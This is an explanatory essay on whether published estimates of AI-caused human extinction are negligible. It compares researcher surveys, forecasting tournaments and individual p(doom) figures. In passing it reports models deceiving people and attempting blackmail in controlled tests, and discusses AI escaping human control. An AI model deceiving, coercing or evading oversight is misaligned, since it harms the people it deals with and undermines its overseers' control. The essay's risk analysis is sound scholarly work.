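# Are published estimates of AI-caused human extinction small enough to count as negligible?

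## What would it mean for a chance of extinction to be negligible?

Published estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction vary widely among researchers, forecasters and employees of AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance at more than one in ten within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A 2022 forecasting tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), produced much lower figures. Specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, spent four months explaining their judgements to each other. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction was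 about one in 260 by 2100 and one in a million by 2030.

People call some of these chances tiny, and some people conclude that nobody needs to act on them. Strictly, a chance is negligible, or *de minimis*, if a person may leave it out of a decision altogether, however bad the outcome would be. Calling a chance negligible in this sense is a strong claim, and a percentage alone isn't enough to establish it.

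### Degrees of belief

Nobody can calculate the probability of human extinction from past cases. Humans have never died out, and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes, that humans differ too much from other species for earlier extinctions to serve as a guide. A figure such as 10% is here a degree of belief, meaning how confident one person is that humans will die out.

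Philosophers have long explained degrees of belief through betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes an analysis in which a person's degree of belief in an event is p if p is the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes to degree 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow thinks 30 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound if it rains. Extinction is awkward to bet on because the winner could never spend the prize. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Philosophers avoid this problem by asking what price a person regards as fair, whether or not she ever bets.

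She may also find a range of prices fair if her opinion is vague, as opinions about AI often are. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of deep learning, told the BBC in one interview both that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that nobody knows how to estimate it.

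Even vague degrees of belief have to obey the laws of probability. If a person's betting prices break those laws, an opponent can trade bets with her at those prices so that she loses money whatever happens. One consequence that comes up constantly in comparisons of risk is that an outcome cannot be less probable than another outcome it includes. Somebody who gives a 5% chance to a disaster within a hundred years must give at least 5% to that disaster at any time. AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes this point about the research group's own surveys of AI researchers.

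### Orders of magnitude and expected value

These estimates are rough, so they are best compared by order of magnitude, or factor of ten. One in ten and one in 260 are about one and a half orders of magnitude apart, while one in 260 and one in a million are more than three and a half apart. The middle figure is therefore much closer to the high one, which is easy to miss when all three are written as percentages (10%, 0.38% and 0.0001%). Toby Ord, a philosopher whose book *The Precipice* contains some of the best-known estimates of this kind, claimed only "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability" for his numbers, as quoted by ÓhÉigeartaigh. Estimates can get even the order of magnitude wrong. Before the RHIC particle collider began operating, physicists considered whether its collisions might destroy the earth, and their published figures ranged from one in 100,000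 to one in 50 million, a spread of almost three orders of magnitude.

How much an outcome should count in a decision depends on how good or bad it is as well as how likely it is. The standard rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results to get the expected value. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies amounts to 830 million expected deaths, and a one-in-260 chance to about 32 million. A one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,300, and governments spend heavily to prevent disasters that would kill that many people.

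Treating a chance as negligible means departing from this rule by counting a very small probability as zero. The departure is larger if the calculation includes the people who would never be born after an extinction, as longtermists (philosophers who give great moral weight to the far future) think it should. The stakes are then so large that multiplying them by even a tiny probability can give an enormous number.

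### Which disaster

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) reports two 10% estimates for very different outcomes. The first is Hinton's figure for the death of all humans. The second comes from a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance that AI systems will cause over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, within five years without more safeguards. A million deaths is about one eight-thousandth of humanity, and the financial losses could occur without any deaths.

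Published estimates mostly concern one of four outcomes. Extinction is the death of all humans. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* as "the last human drawing the last breath". The organisers of the 2022 tournament used a slightly broader definition that included any fall of the population below 5,000.

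Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as an irreversible collapse or a lasting disempowerment in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, without any say in their civilisation's future. AI Impacts asked researchers about an outcome of this broader kind in its latest survey, and the median answer was 10%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, rightly warned readers not to interpret that as a 10% chance of extinction.

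Global catastrophe has no agreed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, defines it as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Other writers have proposed thresholds of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage. The choice of threshold can change the probability greatly. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of 2% a year. With a threshold of 10% of the population, the rate drops to 0.2% a year, but about one event in five centuries is little evidence for any rate.

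The fourth outcome, "doom", has no single definition. People in the AI industry use "p(doom)" for their personal probability of an AI-caused disaster. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) found that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A p(doom) can be compared with another number only if the speaker has said which disaster they mean and by when.

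Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than existential catastrophe as a whole. Existential and global catastrophes overlap, but neither category includes all of the other. For example, a war that killed a fifth of humanity but left the rest able to rebuild would be only a global catastrophe, while a permanent takeover by machines that killed no one would be only an existential one.

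### Why extinction is a stronger claim than collapse

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reject two inferences that popular accounts tend to merge: that worldwide disruption would mean the collapse of civilisation, and that collapse would mean extinction. Large populations might survive even if states, industry and communications all disappeared. An argument for extinction also has to explain why intervention would fail, why nobody would survive in remote places, and why any survivors would not adapt.

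Even horrifying events can fall far short of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate that diseases Europeans carried across the Atlantic killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. In one model, a nuclear war between Russia and the United States kills more than five billion people and leaves around three billion alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that total extinction remains "a very high bar" even for several such threats combined.

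Sienicki and Sienicki put the relation into a formula. Applied to extinction, it is

P(extinction through a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q),

where Q is the probability that humanity escapes extinction, given that the catastrophe happens. If Q is 0.9, extinction by this route is one order of magnitude less likely than the catastrophe; if Q is 0.99, two orders. Somebody can therefore expect AI to cause a global catastrophe and still think extinction very improbable, without contradicting herself.

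People who take extinction seriously generally think that Q would be low for AI in particular. A plague stops when it runs out of people to infect, but a highly capable system that had escaped human control might go on altering the earth's environment for its own purposes whether or not anyone survived. Sceptics answer that this argument leaves out the steps that would lead to extinction. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a lethal virus depends on sequence, temperature and the order of assembly, and that an attempt would be more likely to fail than succeed. His point applies to only one weapon, and much of the disagreement about extinction is over what a system far more capable than present ones could do.

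### By when

A chance of one in a million means one thing for next year and another for the next century. Estimates of AI risk usually run to a date, such as 2030 or 2100, whereas officials often state limits on risk per year, so a comparison needs a conversion. If the risk is r in every year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − r)^T. The total probability of disaster over the period is P = 1 − (1 − r)^T. Solving for the yearly risk gives

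r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

Suppose engineers give a dam a 20% chance of failing within 50 years. If the risk is the same each year, the dam's chance of surviving any one year is the fiftieth root of 0.8, or about 0.9955, so its yearly chance of failing is about 0.45%, or one in 225. Dividing 20% by 50 gives 0.4%, which is slightly too low because the dam can fail in a later year only if it has survived the earlier ones. When the total chance is around 1%, division is accurate enough.

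Converting estimates to annual rates can change how they compare. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that scientists used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to put the risk of extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 a year. The superforecasters' estimate of one in a million by 2030 is close to that number, but it covered some eight years, so it comes to roughly one in eight million a year.

The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which forecasters do not expect of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert, asked to suppose that AI progresses slowly, gave an AI-caused global catastrophe a probability of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. These figures imply an annual risk of about 0.02% until 2030, 0.05% from then until 2050, and 0.02% afterwards. A single average for the whole period, a little under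 0.03%, would be too low between 2030 and 2050 and too high before and after. The forecasts also depend on the assumed pace of progress, with a median of 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly.

### What "small" can mean

Even once the outcome and time horizon are fixed, people who call a risk small may be making any of three judgments. They may mean that it is negligible, so it can be ignored in the decision and nobody needs to spend anything on it. They may mean that it is tolerable, meaning too large to ignore but permissible if those responsible reduce it as far as is reasonable. Or they may think it is large but worth accepting for some benefit, as a patient might agree to an operation that kills one in fifty because the disease is worse.

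Whether a risk is negligible depends only on its probability. Whether it is tolerable also depends on what further reductions would cost, and whether it is worth accepting depends on the size of the benefit and who receives it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of doom a benevolent planner would "tolerate" in exchange for faster economic growth. Despite that word, the planner is judging whether the risk is worth accepting, since the risk is weighed against a benefit. Even if the answer were several percent, a risk of that size would not be negligible, because the planner would still have good reason to reduce it if that could be done cheaply.

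People can also confuse the baseline risk, which is the total probability that the bad outcome happens, with the difference made, which is the amount by which one act, person or policy changes that probability. Suppose the baseline risk of extinction is 5%, a treaty would lower it to 4.9%, and one diplomat's work raises the chance of getting the treaty by one in a thousand. The treaty makes a difference of one in a thousand and the diplomat a difference of one in a million, while the baseline stays near one in twenty. It would be a mistake to call the danger negligible because one diplomat can do so little about it, or to infer from the size of the danger that the diplomat's effect is large.

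Do any published estimates fall below a threshold that philosophers or regulators have seriously proposed, when both cover the same outcome and time period? And is the case for acting on these estimates a Pascal's mugging, an argument for making a sacrifice now that relies on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff?

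## How likely do AI researchers and developers say extinction is?

The broadest evidence of what AI researchers believe comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them four times since 2016. The median answers in its recent surveys are 5% or 10% for a broader outcome that includes extinction. Individual researchers and developers have publicly given estimates from less than 0.01% to 99.9%, often without saying exactly what they expect to happen or by when.

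### The AI Impacts surveys

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI research venues. It offered them payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those contacted.

Two questions covered extinction-level outcomes. In the first, worded the same for everyone, respondents assumed that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the second, they gave the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts wrote three versions of the second question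 and assigned them at random. The general version covered any such outcome from future advances in AI, with no time limit. The control version covered only outcomes caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems. The 100-year version added a 100-year limit to the general one.

| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
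| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, control version | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, 100-year version | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The medians exaggerate the difference between the versions. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can drop from 10% to 5% when the share of people answering 10% or more falls from slightly above half to slightly below. The control version should have received lower answers than the general one because it leaves out disasters with other causes. Its answers were higher, but a gap of four percentage points between random groups of this size may be due to chance.

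The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the general version. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, gives a mean of 14.4% for the 100-year version but calls it "extinction risk", although the question also covered disempowerment.

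Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so a researcher can expect AI to turn out well and still think the worst case is far from negligible. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner but did not become more worried. The year by which they gave even odds to machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while their mean probability for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Another team's 2019 survey of AI researchers, which used the same scale, found a median of 2%.

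AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, it sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general version, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The mean across all three versions was 18.2% among 1,489 respondents, so the control and 100-year versions together must also have averaged about 18%. Of these respondents, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

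The median doubled, but opinion changed only slightly. If the three versions are pooled for 2023 as well, about 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, up about four percentage points in a year. That increase was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

Opinion may have moved again since. In December 2024, 34% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But the two surveys had different questions and respondents, and a preference about speed can't be converted into a probability of disaster.

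### Objections to the surveys

Critics most often object that respondents may not be representative. Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not answer, and researchers who worry about AI have more reason than others to spend 15 minutes on a survey about its future.

AI Impacts replies that most people could not have known that extinction would come up. The 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and the first reference to extinction came on the third page of questions. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and many of them probably left before reaching that page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Only about one respondent in ten said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median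 estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

That last result is good evidence that the 5% median did not come from a core of especially worried researchers. It doesn't show what the non-respondents think, though, and their answers could change the exact median fairly easily. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. If only 48% of the non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone AI Impacts contacted would be below 5%. But for that median to fall below one in a thousand, over half of the non-respondents would have to put the chance below that, which would make them very different from the colleagues who replied.

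AI Impacts found some differences between those who replied and those who did not. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to predict less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People whose first degree was from Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate pulls the result down. In 2024 the group asked non-respondents why they had not replied. Only twelve of many thousands answered, too few to support a conclusion, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from research of this kind.

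Few people answered the question with a time limit, which has drawn another complaint. But AI Impacts randomly chose who would see that question, and almost everyone who received a version of the question answered it.

Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. According to Portfolio, the survey team says this is because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its addresses. It is unclear which way this skews the results. In 2023, respondents from industry and from universities both gave medians of at least 5%, but "industry" includes many companies that don't build frontier AI. Company researchers who have spoken publicly about extinction mostly give higher numbers than the survey median, though people who choose to speak about a danger don't reliably represent colleagues who do not.

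Some critics suspect that respondents who write 5% mean something far smaller. AI Impacts replies that someone whose true guess was one in a million, but who felt obliged to write a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to interpret as imprecise ways of writing a tiny chance. Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers are not trained forecasters and that question wording affects their predictions.

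For estimating extinction risk, the survey's wording is a more serious problem than its response rate, because someone worried only about disempowerment could honestly answer 10%. AI Impacts says it chose the broad wording to include any effective end of humanity. It says it does not know how much of the answer concerns literal extinction, but that "there is some evidence that the fraction is low", because some respondents described other outcomes in their written comments. If extinction made up a fifth of a typical 10% answer, the chance of extinction would be 2%, and if it made up a hundredth, 0.1%. Some evidence favours the higher end of this range, since AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, who considered extinction alone, gave a median of 3% by 2100.

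The surveys also do not show that researchers think about extinction much. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. But a researcher can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which she may regard as certain.

### People who work on AI risk

Estimates are much higher among people who have chosen to engage with the danger. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and the study of existential risk, surveyed attendees. The 59 who agreed to make their answers public gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a higher median, between 40% and 60%, among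 the audience at a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard University, who answered a question adapted from AI Impacts before the event began.

These groups selected themselves, and few people would attend a summit on existential security unless they saw a threat to it. Some may have joined the field because they were already worried, in which case their estimates add little to the broad surveys. Others may have become worried by studying the subject, in which case they know something that other AI researchers do not. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about the effects of advanced AI gave somewhat higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, which fits both explanations. The 25% is best treated as the opinion of a particular community, and it is useful mainly for showing how high informed estimates go.

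*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on a wider range of specialists. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The 272 participants considered 24 kinds of risk and rated the likelihood and severity of those in which they had expertise. This study is the source of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's 10% estimate for more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. Extinction would count as such an event, so the experts could not consistently give it more than a 10% chance over those five years, but the rating provides no other information about how likely they think extinction is.

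All the participants also chose the three risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. "Dangerous capabilities", the category among the five leading concerns closest to the usual extinction scenarios, received 21.6%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so their worries were widely spread. A five-year window also favours harms already under way over a disaster that would need systems nobody has yet built.

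### Named researchers and developers

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Alignment Science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reports that this was his personal view and that Anthropic had assigned no official probability to extinction.

The summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times article misstates the period Hubinger's estimate covers. It gives a 10% chance "this decade", which would end in 2030, whereas Hubinger's decade ends in 2036. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, but the same risk before the end of 2030 would be more than twice that annual rate. The confusion may come from Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's remarks. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the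 end of the decade, but gave no probability.

Geoffrey Hinton's 10% concerns the same outcome and almost the same period. International Business Times reports that he confirmed the figure when the BBC interviewer asked him to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 10% to 20%, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which repeats a list from Wikipedia, has him at 50%. Neither figure is dated. The BBC interview is the better source because the outcome and period are both known, but Hinton called 10% not unreasonable, which is weaker than giving it as his own estimate.

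Two more estimates come from interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026) that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Neither report gives a date by which extinction would happen, so these figures cannot be converted into yearly rates or compared directly with Hubinger's.

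Palisade does not claim that its interviewees are typical. It approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were the most likely to accept, and safety team members are over-represented. By the time of SMARTmania's report, Palisade had published 12 of its 22 recorded interviews.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. This is often misquoted as his estimate for extinction. His chance of extinction might be much lower than 10%, but it can't be worked out from this range. The overview *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes his figure in a list that it introduces with an estimate of extinction risk, though it warns a few lines later that definitions of "doom" vary.

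That list puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at the top with more than 95%, but International Business Times describes him as rejecting percentages altogether. In their book, he and Nate Soares claim that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. To turn that conditional claim into a probability of extinction, one has to multiply by the chance that somebody builds it that way. Someone who fully accepted the claim, but saw a one-in-three chance that governments would permanently stop such systems, would estimate the probability at about 67%.

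The Los Angeles Times mentions the suspicion that AI companies stress the dangers of their products to attract regulation that would keep out competitors. Mary Phuong, another Google DeepMind researcher in Palisade's series, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Coxon's actions don't fit the marketing theory well, since he gave up his job and accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly. Insiders' opinions also depend on who chooses to work at AI companies. Someone who thought AI was almost certain to kill everyone might refuse to work on it, and Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. Someone who thought the danger was imaginary would be unlikely to join a safety team.

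### Low estimates and refusals to estimate

The best-known dissenter is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate as under 0.01%. LeCun has also said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity.

LeCun's asteroid comparison implies a much lower probability than his figure of "under 0.01%". The last asteroid known to have caused a mass extinction struck about 66 million years ago. One impact in 66 million years is a rate of about one in 660,000 per century, which is about 66 times lower than 0.01%. Some humans might also survive such an impact, which would make the chance of extinction by asteroid lower still. LeCun may have meant the comparison as a vivid way of calling the danger remote, and "under 0.01%" is only an upper limit, so the two statements are consistent. But whether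 his estimate is negligible depends on which statement a reader uses, and neither includes a time horizon.

LeCun has long argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will decide which goals AI systems pursue. Much of his disagreement with Hubinger is over the second point. Hubinger says that researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and are not clearly on track to find one. LeCun's confidence is reasonable if engineers can set a system's goals reliably, but if they can't, even a system with no wish to dominate could do great damage in pursuit of a goal that nobody meant to give it.

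The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman disputes an earlier step in the argument. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he traces the fear of extinction to the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one at an accelerating rate. He grants that existing systems can improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train its underlying language model. But he argues that people supplied the framework and the objective in each case.

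Klainerman uses an example from biology to show how far this is from a self-sustaining process. After seventy years of work, he says, chemists can make many components of a living cell but cannot assemble them into something that lives, because reactions that succeed separately may fail when combined. He also doubts that a system trained to reduce a measurable error could arrive at a new conceptual framework, and asks what error such a system would have reduced in moving from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He considers it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone.

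Klainerman's argument counts against one route to superintelligence, and against a rapid arrival by that route. It has less force against slower progress in which human researchers keep supplying the new ideas, which is roughly what he expects. It also doesn't apply to disasters that need no superintelligence, such as people using AI to design a virus. Klainerman gives good reasons to lower an estimate, but lowering it to one in a million would take further argument.

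The optimists described in the Los Angeles Times rely more on experience. They argue that past predictions of doom, from overpopulation to the Y2K computer bug, mostly failed because people noticed the problem and dealt with it. They add that even a very strong AI system would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would give the authorities a chance to intervene. These arguments also support a lower estimate, but the optimists do not give a number.

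Many worried researchers also avoid giving numbers. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential early paper on AI safety with Amodei, spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Bengio has compared the present course to Russian roulette, but this should not be read as an estimate of one in six. Declining to give a number is a sensible response to such a hard question, and it should not be counted as an estimate that the chance is zero or small.

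### Low risk now, 10% within a decade

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what dangers they found. A system card may rate a risk from the model as "low" or "very low" while researchers at the same company give a 10% chance of human extinction. These statements can seem contradictory, and a suspicious reader may conclude that one of them is insincere.

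A system card, however, covers one existing model with its current abilities and safeguards, while Hubinger's estimate covers every system that any company or government will build in the next ten years, including systems much more capable than today's. Financial Express reports that soon after giving his estimate, Hubinger himself said that the risk from current models remained low. Anthropic's researchers have seen models deceive people and attempt blackmail in controlled tests, but those tests do not show that present systems could kill everyone.

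A researcher can consistently hold both judgements, calling the risk from this year's models very low while giving a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. If the chance of extinction from AI is one in ten thousand in the first year and doubles every year as systems become more powerful, it reaches about 5% in the tenth year. The chance of extinction at some point in the ten years is then about 10%, with nearly half of that in the final year. The doubling is invented for the example, but any forecast in which the danger lies mainly with future systems will also put most of the risk in later years.

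The two statements don't conflict, because a rating for one model is not a prediction that all of the company's models, and its competitors' models, will stay at very low risk for the whole decade. The rating also has no definite size without a number, since "very low" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a billion.

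## What do forecasters say, and how low do the lowest figures go?

Forecasters have given much lower estimates than AI researchers. The best-known ones come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Unlike in the AI Impacts surveys, participants were asked about extinction separately from other disasters, and every question had a date attached. The superforecasters' median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, with individual answers ranging from exactly zero to more than 10%.

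### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants. According to a summary Hadshar co-wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the question on AI-caused extinction. Specialists in other dangers, such as nuclear war, also answered it.

Over four stages, participants made forecasts and wrote out their reasons, then revised both in teams, where superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other. Each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

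Most forecasting tournaments reward people for how close their forecasts come to what happens. That can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the reward, and even if humanity survives, nobody can score a forecast for 2100 until 2100. Shortly before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that it is hard to find short-term events that reliably indicate what will happen in the long run.

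For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave her own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. She scored higher the closer those predictions came to their actual answers. If she believed that extinction by 2100 had a 5% chance but predicted a superforecaster median of 0.4%, she would score well on that prediction, because the actual median was 0.38%, even though her own forecast was 13 times that.

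Reciprocal scoring measures how well someone understands other forecasters, which may not reflect how well they understand the danger. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that participants could also earn money by persuading others and by correctly forecasting smaller events on the way to extinction, such as a minor pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange. Most of the prize money therefore did not depend on the extinction forecasts. This partly answers the suspicion that superforecasters gave low numbers because nobody can profit from predicting the end of the world.

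### The medians

| Group | Number | Extinction by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring | 16 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring | 5 | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The superforecasters' estimate of one in a million covers only the eight years to 2030. Their median for 2050 is 300 times higher, at about one in 3,300, and their median for 2100 is nearly 13 times higher than that. Quoting one in a million as their view of AI risk leaves out almost all of the risk they expected this century.

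The experts' median estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but their median for 2100 was only about eight times as high.

Participants also estimated the probability that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100. The median was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. The median for extinction was about a sixth of the median for catastrophe among superforecasters and a quarter among experts. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the median forecaster may be a different person on each question. But they suggest that the two groups had fairly similar views on whether an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, and disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

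The superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put the chance of catastrophe at 1.82%, close to the figure for superforecasters in general, but the chance of extinction at only 0.088%, or about one in 1,100. Under the formula from Sienicki and Sienicki, they gave humanity about a 95% chance of escaping extinction if the catastrophe happened, compared with roughly 82% for all the superforecasters. The top scorers' lower extinction figure came almost entirely from greater confidence that some people would survive.

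Whether the 0.088% deserves more trust than the 0.38% depends on what reciprocal scoring measures. Hadshar cites evidence that people who score well on it also make more accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades. Superforecasters and experts predicted the experts' answers about equally well, and the superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Many of them belong to a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts, so their higher scores may partly reflect familiarity with each other's opinions, which is weak evidence that they can predict the future. The top fifth also contained only 16 superforecasters and five AI experts, so a few different answers could have moved either median considerably.

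Before forecasting, participants received notes that listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them 5%. The list may have pulled the experts' answers, which had a median of 3%, towards those estimates. It can't easily explain the superforecasters' low figures, since any pull would have been upwards.

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a leading danger, so selection may explain part of the experts' greater worry, as at the Summit on Existential Security. Hadshar lists an estimate of 1.9% by 2100 from Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone. That figure is between the two groups' medians.

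### What the superforecasters would have done about it

The superforecasters still thought AI risk deserved attention, despite their own low estimates. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different existential risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share each time.

After the tournament, superforecasters also answered a question about how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. They put nuclear war first and AI second. This fits their forecasts, which gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost double the figure for AI. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded compared with better-established concerns.

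These answers show that superforecasters considered AI risk worth some attention relative to other dangers. Every option on the list was a way of preventing catastrophe, so the answers don't show how much participants would have taken from schools or hospitals to reduce AI risk.

### If artificial general intelligence arrives

The superforecasters' estimate was low partly because they doubted that very powerful AI would arrive soon. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as a world in which cheap AI systems can fully replace human labour, or one that AI has transformed just as profoundly.

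The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median of 0.225% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave medians of 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI experts who took this survey gave 2% for extinction by 2100 without that assumption, and 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200 with it.

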